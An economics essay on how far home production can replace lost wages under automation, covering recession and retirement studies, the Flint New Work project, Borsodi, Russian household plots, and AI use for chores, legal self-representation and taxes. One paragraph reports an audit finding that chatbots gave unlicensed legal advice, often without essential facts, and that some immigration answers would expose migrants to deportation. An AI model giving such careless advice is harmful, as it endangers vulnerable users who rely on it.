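Mechanizing home laundry took more than a cheap machine small enough for one family. Mechanical washing machines were on sale in the United States by 1869, and at the end of the century the Sears catalogue offered several for between $2.50 and $4.25. Yet Greenwood and colleagues report that 98% of households still used a 12-cent scrubboard in 1900. Without taps and drains, somebody had to fill and empty the tub by hand. The machines spread once homes had piped water, electricity and small motors, and households bought the water and electricity from large central suppliers. Home laundry therefore replaced one kind of purchase with others that cost less.

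For work to move into the home, hired labour also had to be expensive. Servants became scarce as other jobs opened up and immigration fell, and laundries had to raise pay as wages rose elsewhere. Full automation would remove this labour cost for both laundries and restaurants.

Households that moved work from the market into the home also had income. Poorer families bought appliances later than rich ones, after prices had fallen. The share of married American women with paid jobs doubled between 1950 and 1980, while automatic washers, dryers and second cars became common. So far, new household machines have spread as wage work increased, and households have bought them with wages.

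## When people lose their wages, how much does home production make up?

Economists have studied people who lost paid work in recessions, through layoffs and at retirement. These people gained free time and lost earnings, as most workers would under full automation, but usually the loss was temporary or they had a pension. They did more work at home, which seems to have made up for a good part of what they lost in food but much less of what they lost in other consumption.

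### Where the lost hours go

The best evidence on hours comes from the Great Recession, the US downturn that began in December 2007. *Time Use during the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013) used diaries from the American Time Use Survey for 2003 to 2010. People spent roughly 30% of the lost hours of paid work on home production and about 50% on leisure, mainly sleep and television. They spent only 2 to 6% on job search.

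A simple before-and-after comparison gives a very different answer. As Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis show in *Time Use During Recessions* (2011), an earlier version of the study, the rise in leisure between 2006–08 and 2009–10 equalled about 80% of the lost paid hours, while home production barely changed. But home production had been falling for years before the recession, so holding steady was a rise relative to the trend. To remove the trend, they compared states where paid work fell a lot with states where it fell little:

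change in hours of an activity = α − β × change in hours of paid work + an allowance for the nationwide trend

β is the share of lost paid hours that goes to the activity. Cooking, cleaning, laundry and similar chores took about 13%, shopping 8%, repairs and upkeep of the home 7%, and care of other adults 4%. Counting childcare, which took another 6%, brings home production to a little over a third of the lost hours.

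State averages include people who kept their jobs and people whose partners lost theirs, so β does not measure what one laid-off worker does. As a rough guide, though, a 30% share would mean 12 more hours of home production a week for someone who lost a 40-hour job. If each hour saved as much money as an hour's pay, those hours would make up 30% of the lost earnings. Most would save less, because an hour of work at home that saved more than an hour's pay would usually have been worth doing before the job ended.

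The pandemic produced a larger response. Between February and April 2020, average paid work in the United States fell by 6.25 hours a week. Leukhina and Yu (2022), in *Home Production and Leisure during the COVID-19 Recession*, estimate that home production rose by 2.65 hours, or 42.4% of the loss. They value the extra work at $39.65 billion a month, or 13.55% of the fall in monthly GDP. An earlier version of the paper estimated 34% of the hours and 10.5% of the GDP loss. In both versions, home production made up a much smaller share of the lost output than of the lost hours. Some of the extra home production came from the 36% of workers who switched to working remotely, and with schools and restaurants closed, families had little choice but to do more at home.

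People seem to put a similar share of their lost work hours into home production whether or not there is a crisis. Cacciatore, Gnocchi and Hauser (2023) extended the comparison of states and found similar shares when economic uncertainty was high and when it was low.

### Food, where home production helps most

We can't tell from hours alone whether people live as well as before. Aguiar and Hurst (2004), in *Consumption vs. Expenditure*, examined this for food, using US Department of Agriculture surveys from 1989–91 and 1994–96. Interviewers visited people at home and recorded everything they had eaten and drunk over two or three days. The surveys also recorded each household's food spending. Data on cooking and shopping time came from a separate survey.

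Retired people spent 17% less on food than similar people who had not retired, but 53% more time shopping for it and preparing it. They consumed the same amounts of calories, protein, vitamins and calcium. They were just as likely to buy branded products and to eat in restaurants with table service, and they saved on eating out mainly by going to fast food places less often.

Unemployed people cut their food spending by a similar amount, 19%, but they ate worse. Aguiar and Hurst measured this with an index that uses a person's whole diet to estimate how much money they expect to have over their lifetime. Richer people, for example, eat more fresh fruit and shellfish and fewer hot dogs. The diets of the unemployed matched those of people with 5 to 6% lower lifetime resources. Other research had found that losing a job lowers yearly income by 8 to 10% for a long time, so their diets worsened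 about as much as one would expect if they had become permanently poorer. The unemployed also increased their time on home production by less than retirees did.

Later work has challenged the finding that retirees eat as well as they did before retiring. In *Changes in Nutrient Intake at Retirement*, Stephens and Toohey (2025) used surveys spanning 40 years and data that followed the same people over time, and found that food intake falls at retirement. A fall in calories alone might only mean that people who leave physical jobs need less food, but retirees' intake of other nutrients fell too. Stephens and Toohey also argue that the original diet index can badly understate the effect of retirement. When they corrected the index in the 2018 version of the paper, they found that retirement lowered it by more than unemployment did. Because their evidence is broader, it now seems likelier that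 home production only partly protects retirees' diets.

Nevo and Wong estimated how far home production cushioned food consumption for the average American household in the Great Recession. They had scanner records from about 113,000 households. Purchases on sale, with coupons, of own-brand goods and of large packs each rose by 1.5 to 2 percentage points as a share of household spending. Food spending fell by 8.8%. Lower prices paid accounted for 1.1 points of that, and the quantity of food bought fell by 7.7%. Meanwhile, time spent on home production rose by 3.8%. They combined these figures in a home production function, in which time counts for 35% of what a household eats and bought food for 65%:

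change in food consumption = 0.35 × 3.8% − 0.65 × 7.7% ≈ −3.7%

By this estimate, consumption fell by about 60% less than spending. But Nevo and Wong calculated consumption from the function rather than observing what people ate, and their alternative assumptions gave falls of between 1.5% and 4.4%. If home production time had stayed the same, the formula would give a fall of 5.0%, so the extra hours prevented only about 1.3 percentage points of the decline. Most of the remaining gap between the falls in spending and consumption comes from assuming that the hours people already spent cooking were worth as much as before, even though they had less food to cook.

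### The rest of the budget

Food is unusually easy to replace with home production. In *Households' simultaneous consumption spending and home production responses to retirement*, Been, Rohwedder and Hurd (2017) looked at nearly everything couples buy, using American surveys from 2005 to 2011 that recorded both spending and time use. They counted five kinds of purchase as substitutable spending, meaning that a household's own work could replace them directly.

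| Average spending per year, US couples aged 51 to 80 | Neither partner retired | Both retired |
|---|---|---|
| Dining out | $2,360 | $2,141 |
| Home repair services | $1,871 | $1,313 |
| Vehicle maintenance | $1,045 | $683 |
| Housekeeping services | $488 | $383 |
| Gardening services | $331 | $386 |
| All substitutable spending | $6,237 | $5,013 |
| All spending except durable goods | $53,792 | $43,655 |

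The five averages add up to slightly less than the substitutable totals that Been and colleagues report. Among couples still at work, substitutable spending was between 11 and 12% of all spending other than durable goods such as cars. The list leaves out groceries, where careful shopping can save money. It also omits childcare, because the couples were older and mostly had no small children. A young family could replace a larger share of its spending.

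Retired couples spent about $10,100 a year less than working couples, but only about $1,200 of that difference was on things that home production can replace. Retired couples may also differ from working ones in other ways, such as age and health, so *Households' joint consumption spending and home production responses to retirement* (Been, Rohwedder and Hurd, 2021, published version) follows the same households over time. When a husband retired, the couple's spending fell by 16%, or about $8,600 a year, and he did 3.7 more hours of home production a week. Those extra hours would have to be worth about $45 each to make up for the whole fall in spending.

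Their second method relies on the jump in retirement at 62, when Americans can first claim Social Security, the public pension. It gave about $39 an hour for husbands and $18 for wives. Both are above the $12.71 an hour that the Bureau of Economic Analysis used for 2020.

The extra work could plausibly make up for the fall in spending on things people can produce at home. The published figures imply that this spending fell by about $2,700 a year when the husband retired, which his additional hours would cover if each were worth $14. The other $5,900 or so of the fall was in purchases that home production cannot easily replace. Not all of it was a loss, because people who stop work no longer need to commute or buy work clothes. When the 2017 version excluded such expenses, the hourly value needed to make up the remaining fall dropped to $27 for husbands and $14 for wives.

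Retirement changes a household's income and free time together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Does Home Production Replace Consumption Spending?* (Been, Rohwedder and Hurd, 2018) separates them by studying older Americans whose houses lost value in the Great Recession, which made them poorer without giving them more time. The working paper, *Home production as a substitute to market consumption?*, reports that when spending fell by 10%, home production rose by about 6.5%, or 1.3 hours for someone who did 20 hours a week (an elasticity of −0.65, which is a different measure from the elasticity of substitution). It also estimates that home production could replace about 12% of total spending. An early analysis, *Responses of Time-use to Shocks in Wealth during the Great Recession* (Been, Hurd and Rohwedder, 2014), found a modest response among people aged 65 and over and none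 among those aged 51 to 64, many of whom still had jobs.

### Why retirees do better than the unemployed

Retirees lose their wages but usually still have an income. In the Netherlands, public and workplace pensions replace 84% of the median person's previous income after tax, and savings and housing wealth bring the figure to roughly 100%. Been and Goudswaard (2020), in *Intertemporal and intratemporal consumption smoothing at retirement*, found no significant drop in Dutch households' total spending at retirement. Retired people did more home production, but they did not use it to replace purchases, and they spent more on things that go with leisure. Their incomes were largely intact, so they had little need to save money by working at home.

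Retirees also know that their wages will stop. Hurd and Rohwedder (2003), in *The Retirement-Consumption Puzzle*, compared how much Americans expected their spending to change at retirement with how much it did change, and found that they had fully anticipated the fall. Retirees have had years to save, and many have paid off a mortgage, a large bill that home production cannot reduce. Bernheim, Skinner and Weinberg (2001) found that spending fell most at retirement among people with little wealth.

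Most unemployed people did not plan to stop earning. Their next job tends to pay less, and they must keep time and money free to look for it. The gap between them and retirees therefore seems to come mainly from differences in assets and transfers, although retirees also do more home production. Someone who lost their wage to automation and had few assets or transfers would be more like an unemployed person whose job search never ends than like a retiree.

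### From a short spell to a permanent loss

Studies of short unemployment probably understate how much a household could learn to make if it lost its wages permanently. People who expect to be back at work within months have much less reason to learn plumbing, plant fruit trees or buy a sewing machine than people who expect never to earn again. Cooking and shopping time also increases more among retirees than among the unemployed, which fits this explanation.

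Some research on hours, however, points the other way. Aguiar and colleagues cite a study by the economists Michael Burda and Daniel Hamermesh, who found that people in areas with temporarily high unemployment put about 75% of their lost paid hours into home production, whereas unemployed people in general put very little of their extra time into it. When laws in Japan and South Korea cut working hours, very little of the freed time went to home production, though those workers still had jobs and so had less need to economise. People may also use a recession to do work they would otherwise have done later, such as painting the house. Aguiar and colleagues raise this possibility for the extra time people spent on their health and education, and it applies to repairs as well.

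The evidence on money is a poorer guide to permanent wage loss, because most households in these studies still had some money. Average paid work in the diaries fell from 32.9 hours a week in 2007 to 30.1 in 2010, so the average household kept most of its earnings. Laid-off workers could buy the groceries they cooked with savings, unemployment benefits or a partner's pay. They could also put off replacing a car or a boiler for a year or two, but households that lost their wages permanently would eventually need to replace them.

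Finally, bargain hunting may save each household less when most people lose their jobs than when one person does. Nevo and Wong estimate that the price savings from sales, coupons, own-brand goods, large packs and discount stores were about 1 to 2 percentage points smaller in 2008–10 than in 2004–07, even though households were using these methods more. Shops did not offer more or deeper discounts to match. Shops can afford large discounts partly because many customers still pay full price, so each household would probably save less if nearly all of them hunted for bargains.

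## What happened when people tried to live from their own production?

The people in the recession studies mostly expected to earn again. Others have tried, by choice or necessity, to live largely from what they made themselves. The attempt most relevant to automation was New Work, which the philosopher Frithjof Bergmann proposed for car workers in Flint, Michigan, in the 1980s, when General Motors (GM) was automating its factories there and moving production elsewhere.

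### Half a year in the factory

Bergmann, who taught at the University of Michigan, thought machines should lighten everyone's work but could not do so while people needed a full-time wage to survive. He and Richard Gull, a philosophy professor at the university's Flint campus, founded the Center for New Work to promote an alternative. Eva Rosenfeld tells its history in Belt Magazine. The movement's own account, New Work New Culture's *The Practice of New Work According to Bergmann*, dates the founding to 1984.

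The centre proposed that GM keep all its workers instead of laying off half, and employ each for six months a year. In the other six months, workers would find out what they "really, really want" to do, and the centre would help them earn money from it. They would also provide for some of their own needs, which Bergmann called high-tech self-providing. As the sociologist Juliet Schor explains in Resilience's *New work centers and HTSP* (2010), households produce some of their own food, shelter, energy, clothing and small manufactured goods, using computers and other advanced equipment so that small-scale work yields a lot per hour.

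Self-providing therefore had to cut a family's bills enough for it to live on much less pay. Suppose a car worker earned $24,000 a year and GM paid only for the months worked, so the family lost $12,000. Among the older American couples in the retirement studies, spending that home production could replace was about 12% of the total, which here would be less than $3,000. The family would have to make up the rest by producing things that people normally buy from industry, or by earning money from its chosen work. Bergmann also hoped that employers and local councils would support people during their months away from the factory.

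### What the centre did, and why it faded

The centre worked from the ground floor of a house that a Catholic church had donated. With local teachers, it developed a course on how automation would change jobs, and four Flint high schools tried the course in 1986–87. It made television and radio programmes and helped form a housing coalition that retrained workers to build cheap, sustainable homes. The coalition built a few on the city's north side.

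The six-month plan needed GM's agreement. Bergmann told managers that rested workers would miss less work, have lower medical costs and produce more. After a year of talks, GM's Willow Run plant rejected the plan in 1988. Gull, who had come to doubt both the plan and Bergmann, later said that managers had mostly wanted to look progressive. Within a few years both men had stopped working in Flint.

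Workers also had reasons for caution. In January 1984, union members at a Buick plant voted against a shorter working week that would have let GM rehire 1,700 people. Gull interviewed some of them and argued that the terms threatened their job security and the union's bargaining power. Most car workers who supported the centre wanted help with job losses and cared less about its philosophy. The keenest supporters included several older workers at GM's spark plug plant. In 1982 they had won the right to share jobs and pay, rotating by season as they approached retirement.

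Because GM never adopted the plan, Flint provides no evidence on whether families could live on half a year's wages and their own production.

### From Flint to 3D printing

Bergmann later promoted New Work in South Africa, India, British Columbia, Detroit and Germany. At a Detroit conference covered by Shareable, he argued that the loss of jobs was the start of a new age rather than a passing recession. His movement increasingly put its hopes in fab labs, shared workshops with programmable machines such as laser cutters and 3D printers. One group of allies predicted in the Boggs Center's *RE-Imagining Work at Detroit 2012* that small workshops on every block would make clothes, shoes, electricity, microwave ovens and motorcycles without large capital investments. AlterNet's *Can New Economic Model Save Detroit From Financial Collapse?* (2014) describes a charter school whose pupils would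 learn to build their own furniture and later sell what they made.

The results have been much smaller. The movement and a partner company built a prototype electric scooter with four printable main parts. The movement also promotes an open-source shoe. It estimates that people make 0.005% of the things they need every day, and says that raising this to 5% would be a huge step. Even then, households would have to buy the other 95%, whatever the cost of printing. The movement also concedes that Bergmann's full "Center of New Work" does not exist. Several of the projects it lists, such as a food shop and a canteen in a former tobacco factory in Linz, Austria, are ordinary paid businesses.

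Schor makes the supporters' case most clearly. Unemployed people have time but little cash, and a shared centre can buy machines that none of them could afford alone. Members learn skills from each other, and the work gets easier as the methods improve. Schor also thinks making things is deeply satisfying, and that the satisfaction may do more than the savings to spread the practice. But the article gives no figures for what a household would save.

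Steven Dandaneau, a sociologist from Flint who studied the centre in the early 1990s, thought its message was perverse. The centre told people who had lost their income that they now had "job-free time", and blamed the city's decline on residents who would not adapt, when companies had chosen to move the work away. Rosenfeld adds that New Work has taken hold best in Germany, where national wealth, welfare support and shorter working hours make it easier for people to rethink their jobs.

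### Ralph Borsodi's accounts

Sixty years before the Flint centre, Ralph Borsodi, a New York office worker, tried something close to high-tech self-providing, with an electric range and a pressure cooker instead of a 3D printer. He, his wife and their two sons lost their rented home in 1920 and bought a run-down house on seven acres, nearly two hours from the city. He set out his theory in *This Ugly Civilization* (1929) and described the family's experience in *Flight from the City* (1933).

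The family raised poultry, goats, fruit and vegetables, and canned about 400 quarts for each winter. They ground flour, wove cloth and made some of their clothes. Over twelve years, they built three houses and a barn from stones on their land. After the first year they stopped producing for sale. Borsodi's brother had once spent a season producing chickens and eggs for the market, and was left with pocket money after paying for feed and supplies.

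Borsodi's theory began with his wife's home-canned tomatoes. He added up the ingredients, electricity, equipment and her labour, all at market prices, and found that her tomatoes cost 20 to 30% less than canned tomatoes from a shop. He concluded that a cannery made them more cheaply, but that its customers also paid for transport, warehousing, advertising and retailing. He put these costs at over two-thirds of the shop price of goods in general. Food eaten where it is made has none of them. Electric motors had also given homes power that only factories once had. He claimed that more than two-thirds of the things families bought could be made more cheaply at home.

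| Borsodi's comparison | Home-made | From a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Wholewheat flour, per pound, including labour | 1.5 cents | 6.5 cents |
| Corn meal, per pound | 1.25 cents | 9 cents |
| Chicken dinner for a group, excluding the cook's labour | $1.59 | $3.46 |

These comparisons overstate the savings from home production. White flour, which Borsodi disapproved of, cost only about 2 cents a pound, so a family content with white bread would have saved very little by milling its own flour. The shop-bought dinner was entirely canned, packed and bakery food that needed only heating, so the test showed only that cooking from ingredients was cheaper than buying ready-made food. A demonstrator from General Electric, which made kitchen appliances, also helped to cook both meals.

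The Borsodis bought all their wheat and nearly all their chicken feed, as well as electricity, machines and some hired help. The yarn for one home-woven suit cost $4.50, but a tailor charged $30 to make it. At first Borsodi kept his job, which paid $50 a week. He bought the $4,000 property with $500 down and $50 a month, less than the $65 rent he had paid in the city. Later he gave up the job to write and sometimes had little or no income, but he found he could charge more for his time because he needed the work less.

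In Borsodi's own example, moving to a homestead would cut a family's yearly living costs from $2,500 to $1,250. Paying taxes and upkeep instead of rent would save $500, although instalments like his would cost $600 a year until the family owned the house. The other $750, or 30% of the family's former spending, would come from cheaper food, clothing and other expenses. That is a large saving by the standards of the retirement studies, but the family would still need a substantial income.

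### Homesteads for the unemployed

In the early 1930s Borsodi advised welfare agencies in Dayton, Ohio, that wanted to settle unemployed families on the land. He estimated that a homestead would cost about $1,000, including groceries and feed for the first six months. He argued that paying this once made more sense than paying for relief, which cost about $824 a year for a family of five in New York. He still assumed that each family would earn $5 to $10 a week from part-time work and selling its surplus. Thirty-five families began building and planting at the first site in 1933.

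That year the US government set up the Subsistence Homesteads Division with $25 million to create similar communities. According to Kathy Mapes's encyclopedia entry *Subsistence Homesteads Division*, families were to grow food on one to five acres and work part-time in nearby industry. The division funded 34 communities, at an average of $9,114 per homestead. A 1935 government booklet, *A Homestead and Hope*, offered a typical homestead for about $3,000, payable at $12.65 a month, to families earning less than $1,200 a year. Costs varied widely between projects, but on these figures the government paid most of the cost.

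Whether a community did well depended largely on nearby jobs. Mapes counts Duluth, El Monte, San Fernando, Granger and Longview as the most successful, because they had fertile soil and were close to industrial employers. The El Monte project in California had 100 homes, all occupied, on three-quarters of an acre each, and the average family income was $800 in 1936, according to the National Agricultural Library's *Subsistence Homesteads*.

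The least successful communities were for "stranded" workers, such as coal miners whose employers had left. The residents had houses and land, but the division could not attract new industry, and Congress refused to let it build factories. Eleanor Roosevelt had championed Arthurdale, a settlement of 165 families in West Virginia, but by 1940 she thought it had become too dependent on outside aid (Washington Examiner, *Arthurdale's New Deal experiment, and the debate over socialism*).

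The programme ended in 1937. Two years later, Department of Agriculture researchers began studying nine of its communities for *A Place on Earth*. They judged some successes and others failures, while some had become mainly housing projects. They also thought six or seven years was too short for a final verdict.

### Household plots in Russia

In the 1990s, far more people in Russia relied on their own plots, and under much greater pressure. By the end of 1998, average money incomes had fallen by two-thirds since 1990, and only a quarter of workers were being paid in full and on time. Many families already had land because the authorities had given plots to city residents during the Second World War and again in the late 1980s. In 1994, 58% of households had a plot.

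In official figures, these plots' share of Russia's farm output grew during the 1990s mainly because the large state and collective farms produced much less. In 1990 the plots produced over a quarter of the output on about 2% of the cropland, according to *Working Land in Russia* (2006). By the end of the decade they produced more than half. Clarke, Varshavskaya and colleagues point out in *The Myth of the Urban Peasant* (2000) that households' output rose by only 17% between 1990 and 1992 and then stopped growing, while the large farms' output fell by well over half. If households produced 25 units in 1990 and the large farms 75, household output would have risen only to about 29, but it would make up more than half of the total once the large farms' output fell below 29.

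Even the 1990 figure overstated how much the plots produced on their own. Families owned the animals, but almost all the animals grazed on the large farms' land and ate the farms' fodder, so the farms paid part of the cost of what households produced. Rural households' finances did change, and O'Brien, Wegren and Patsiorkovski found that the households became less dependent on the large farms during the 1990s.

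In the cities, home-grown food made up only 8% of the value of what families ate in 1998, compared with 40% in the countryside. Clarke and colleagues surveyed four cities and found that the members of a household working a plot spent a total of 860 hours a year on it, or over 16 hours a week, not counting travel. After paying for land, seeds, tools and transport, they gained about 125 roubles ($20) per person a year, which is about 9 cents an hour for a family of four.

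Families with plots also spent as much money on food as families without them. They grew mainly potatoes, cabbage, carrots and onions, which were cheap, and still bought their bread, meat and milk. Some called the plot their main source of subsistence, but Clarke and colleagues concluded that among city families it was mostly a leisure activity of the better-off. Middle-income households, not the poorest, were the most likely to grow at least half of their potatoes and vegetables.

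In a Russian-language study of working hours on household plots, Kozyreva, Nizamova and Smirnov (2024) found that Russians spent much less time on their plots in 2021 than in 1994. People with steady jobs spent a third less time on them than others. Each month, women with plots worked on them about four hours more than men did, and did 90 hours of housework compared with men's 40. According to the study, the plot remained a burden that many women had not chosen.

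### Land, cash and bought tools

The owners of the homesteads and plots that lasted had bought their land with a salary or received it on favourable terms from the state. Borsodi calculated that a family of five would need three to five acres to grow most of its food and the feed for its animals, or one acre if it ate only vegetables and nuts. Few car workers in Flint would have had that much land, and families without wages after automation would have to pay whatever it cost by then.

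The cases that lasted also had a source of cash. In Russia this was often a pension, the most reliable money income at the time, and city households that included pensioners were more likely to grow food. *Household Income and the Role of Household Plots in Rural Russia* (2006) found that plots were essential to poor families between 2000 and 2003. But losing a job still reduced household income substantially, especially among the poorest fifth, while pensions kept households of retirement age out of poverty.

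Finally, these households could pay for equipment. Russian city families with a car or motorbike were about twice as likely as others to grow their own food, since most plots were some distance from home. *Second Agriculture in Belarus and Ukraine* compares two countries with very different welfare systems. In Belarus, plots helped the poorest households keep up their consumption during the 1998 crisis. Poor Ukrainians had plots too, but apparently could not invest enough in them to get the same protection.

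## What does AI already do for unpaid work at home?

The homesteaders and the Russian families with plots needed land and equipment before they could produce much for themselves, but anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot why the boiler has stopped or how to contest a bill, often for free. So far AI mostly helps people find information, plan and fill in forms. The physical work still needs a person or a robot.

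### What people ask about

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) is the largest record of these questions, covering about 14.7 million interactions with the company's AI services over two weeks in April 2026. Software removed personal details, grouped similar conversations and matched those outside work to the activities in the American Time Use Survey. In the Gemini app and Google's AI search, over 86% of conversations were unrelated to paid work.

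But only 21% of the conversations concerned home production, which covers household tasks, shopping, and professional and personal services. Leisure made up 26.4% and education 20.7%.

Americans ask AI about paperwork and decisions far more than about chores. The share of their non-work conversations that concerns government services and civic duties is almost 20 times the share of non-work waking time they spend on them. For professional and personal care services, the ratio is over seven. People spend so little time on government business that a modest number of questions produces a large ratio, but the pattern also holds for legal and financial matters. Cooking, cleaning and laundry are among the most under-represented relative to the time they take. About half of the medical, legal, financial and government conversations take place outside nine to five, when most of the relevant offices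 are closed.

Iscenko and colleagues suggest that if AI saved Americans an average of 30 minutes of household work a week, the time would be worth about $100 billion a year. But at the $12.02 an hour they use, 30 minutes a week comes to about $312 a year for each adult and a little over $80 billion for the country. The 30 minutes is also an assumption. Nobody has measured the true saving, so their scenarios run from 0.5% to 5% of household work time, or $15 billion to $149 billion. The data show what people asked but not what happened afterward, and a finished conversation may have saved an hour or led to a botched repair.

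### What ChatGPT users did with their time

The best evidence of an actual effect is in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (March 2026), by the economists Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang. They used data on over 200,000 American households that had let the research company Comscore track all browsing on their home computers between 2021 and 2024. They had a language model label about 160,000 websites as productive, leisure or mixed. Google's search engine and Amazon counted as productive, Facebook and Instagram as leisure, and YouTube as mixed.

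The three economists used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to measure its exposure, meaning how useful ChatGPT was likely to be to it. Exposure is the share of browsing time spent on sites, such as Wikipedia or the study site Quizlet, where a chatbot could help with at least four of the five main activities. Simply comparing ChatGPT users with everyone else would mislead, because people often take up a new tool when their lives change. Someone who has just lost a job, for example, may use ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites.

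They then compared the 2022 and 2024 browsing of 42,886 households, allowing for income, age and metropolitan area. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, households were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and their leisure browsing had grown by about 4% more. The method assumes that exposure affected browsing only by leading people to use ChatGPT. On that assumption, the small group of extra users must account for the whole 4%, so each of them must have increased its leisure browsing enormously:

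effect of using ChatGPT ≈ 0.038 ÷ 0.025 ≈ 1.5

Leisure browsing rose by a published estimate of 151 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm), to about 4.5 times its former level. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT, rose by about 1%.

Both estimates are very imprecise. The reported statistics imply a 95% range of about 1.1 to 18 times the former level for leisure browsing, and roughly a third to nearly three times the former level for productive browsing. The best guess is therefore that productive browsing time did not change, but a large rise or fall is also possible.

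Dividing by such a small difference in ChatGPT use also magnifies any error. Suppose households with high exposure in 2021 included many with children doing schoolwork online, and some of those children had left school by 2024. Leisure browsing would have risen in those homes even without ChatGPT. The economists allowed for the broad types of site each household used and found no difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT's release. That makes this explanation less likely, but a small remaining bias would still change the result a great deal.

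### How the 76% to 176% gain comes from a model

The browsing data show how long people spent on a website but not what they got done there, so the economists inferred the gain in efficiency from a model. They first estimated how people spread extra time online, using wet weather, which keeps people indoors. When total browsing rises by 10%, leisure browsing rises by about 13.7% and productive browsing by about 9.3%, which is 0.68 times as much. Without any gain in efficiency, ChatGPT users' productive browsing should therefore have risen much further than it did:

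expected rise = 0.68 × 151 ≈ 102 log points

observed rise ≈ 1 log point

unexplained gap ≈ 101 log points, or a factor of about 2.75

In the model, the gap arises because people finish productive tasks faster, which gives the upper figure of 176%. The lower figure, 76%, comes from assuming that ChatGPT also improved leisure browsing, but only half as much as it improved productive browsing. Other assumptions in the same table give gains as low as 1%.

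The paper calls these percentages "scaled" gains because they describe how far productive time fell short of the expected level, not how much faster people worked. In the model, people respond to faster tasks mainly by doing more of them. Under the assumptions behind the 76% figure, doubling the speed of a task cuts the time spent on it by only about 11%, so the 76% figure implies that tasks went about 32 times as fast. That is hard to believe as an average for everything people did on productive websites, when professionals in a well-known experiment saved about 40% of their time on writing tasks. The study is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT saved people time online, but its figures are a poor guide to how much.

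The productive category is also wider than home production, because it includes education, which fails Reid's third-person test, and job searches. In the half-hour around a visit to ChatGPT, 80% of browsing was on productive sites, and several of the most over-represented sites were for coursework. The data leave out phones and everything people do away from a screen, so they cannot show whether anyone cooked, cleaned or mended more.

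People seem to have spent the time they saved with AI on entertainment and friends, with little sign of learning new skills, according to Blank in *AI's big productivity boost?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. For a household that has lost its wages, this is the most important finding, because extra leisure makes people better off but does not pay for groceries. No study covered so far has found that AI at home replaced lost income, and the browsing study could not have, because it recorded neither earnings nor bills.

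However, most of these households probably still had an income and little need to save money. People who lost paid hours in the Great Recession spent about 30% of those hours on home production. Households without wages might likewise use AI to cut their bills instead of watching more television, but this can't be tested with the browsing data.

### Going to court without a lawyer

The clearest way for AI to save a household money is to replace a professional. In a comment published with Google's data, the economist Diane Coyle notes that paid services that households could do themselves, including childcare and food services, grew from about 11% of American non-farm jobs in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025.

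The best data is on legal work. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share of federal civil cases in which people represented themselves, excluding cases brought by prisoners, rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. Their yearly count of these cases, reported in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, rose from an average of about 23,000 between 2005 and 2022 to 41,490 in 2025.

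Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy cannot prove that AI caused the rise in self-representation. Zhang, Esposito and Yang's *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) partly answers this by comparing ordinary litigants with prisoners, who rarely have access to chatbots, in the same 89 court districts. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among ordinary litigants, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. It rose most where people have to write their own complaint, for example from 26% to 38% in civil rights cases. It did not rise in California's small-claims courts, which use a one-page form. This pattern is consistent with people using AI to draft complaints, though other gradual changes could have contributed.

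More people can file alone without fewer hiring lawyers. Zhang and colleagues model a person who can hire a lawyer, file alone or give up. Suppose that a lawyer costs $4,000 and wins 60% of the time, while filing alone takes effort worth $1,000 and wins 20% of the time. A claim worth $3,000 is not worth pursuing either way. If AI cuts the effort to $200, the person files alone, and no lawyer has lost a client. For a claim worth $8,500, the same cut changes the best choice from hiring the lawyer to filing alone. This household replaces a purchase with its own work and saves $4,000, but its chance of winning falls from 60% to 20%.

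So far the first case seems to be more common. American households' spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12.1% above its earlier trend in 2025, the largest gap in the series. It was already 8.7% above trend in 2021, before ChatGPT, so AI did not cause the whole rise. Some people may have stopped paying lawyers, but the national totals show no general loss of sales. Cases with lawyers also grew 21% between 2022 and 2025. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, though the spending figures come from official statistics.

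More people are filing cases without lawyers, but they are not yet winning more often. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, looked for signs of AI writing in complaints by people without lawyers and flagged 13.9% of those that did not use a standard form. Courts were more likely to dismiss the flagged complaints, and there was no sign of better win rates. Bad drafting could explain this, but so could people filing weak cases that nobody would have filed before. The increase in self-representation accounts for about a third of self-represented cases, so the flagged share looks low if AI drafting explains the whole increase. Either the detector misses many AI-written complaints, or people used AI for advice and wrote the text themselves, or something else also drove the rise.

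Chatbots' legal advice can be poor. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), Escher, Elliott and colleagues turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal help into test conversations for 23 chatbots. They classed 58.4% of the responses as advice that only a lawyer may give. Four lawyers reviewed 40 conversations and found that the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts. Some immigration answers included steps that would make migrants more visible to officials trying to deport them.

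Escher and colleagues want regulators to enforce the rules against unlicensed practice. In Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert criticises a New York bill that would bar chatbots from giving some kinds of professional advice, arguing that it would protect lawyers' and doctors' jobs at consumers' expense. They disagree about whether flawed advice is better than none for people who cannot afford a lawyer, and Escher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet. The tools are improving quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that, on one test of legal work, the share of tasks the best system completed in full rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October.

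### Doing one's own taxes

Surveys from the 2026 tax season give different figures for how many Americans used AI for their returns. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026) puts the figure at 19%, with 11% of filers using AI for the first time. An Adobe poll, reported in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* (2026), found 26%, up from 11% a year earlier. A third survey, described in MyChesCo's *Survey Finds AI Use in Taxes Rising but Privacy Concerns Persist*, found only 11%, even counting people who just planned to use it. AI use seems to be growing, but the level depends on the question and the sample.

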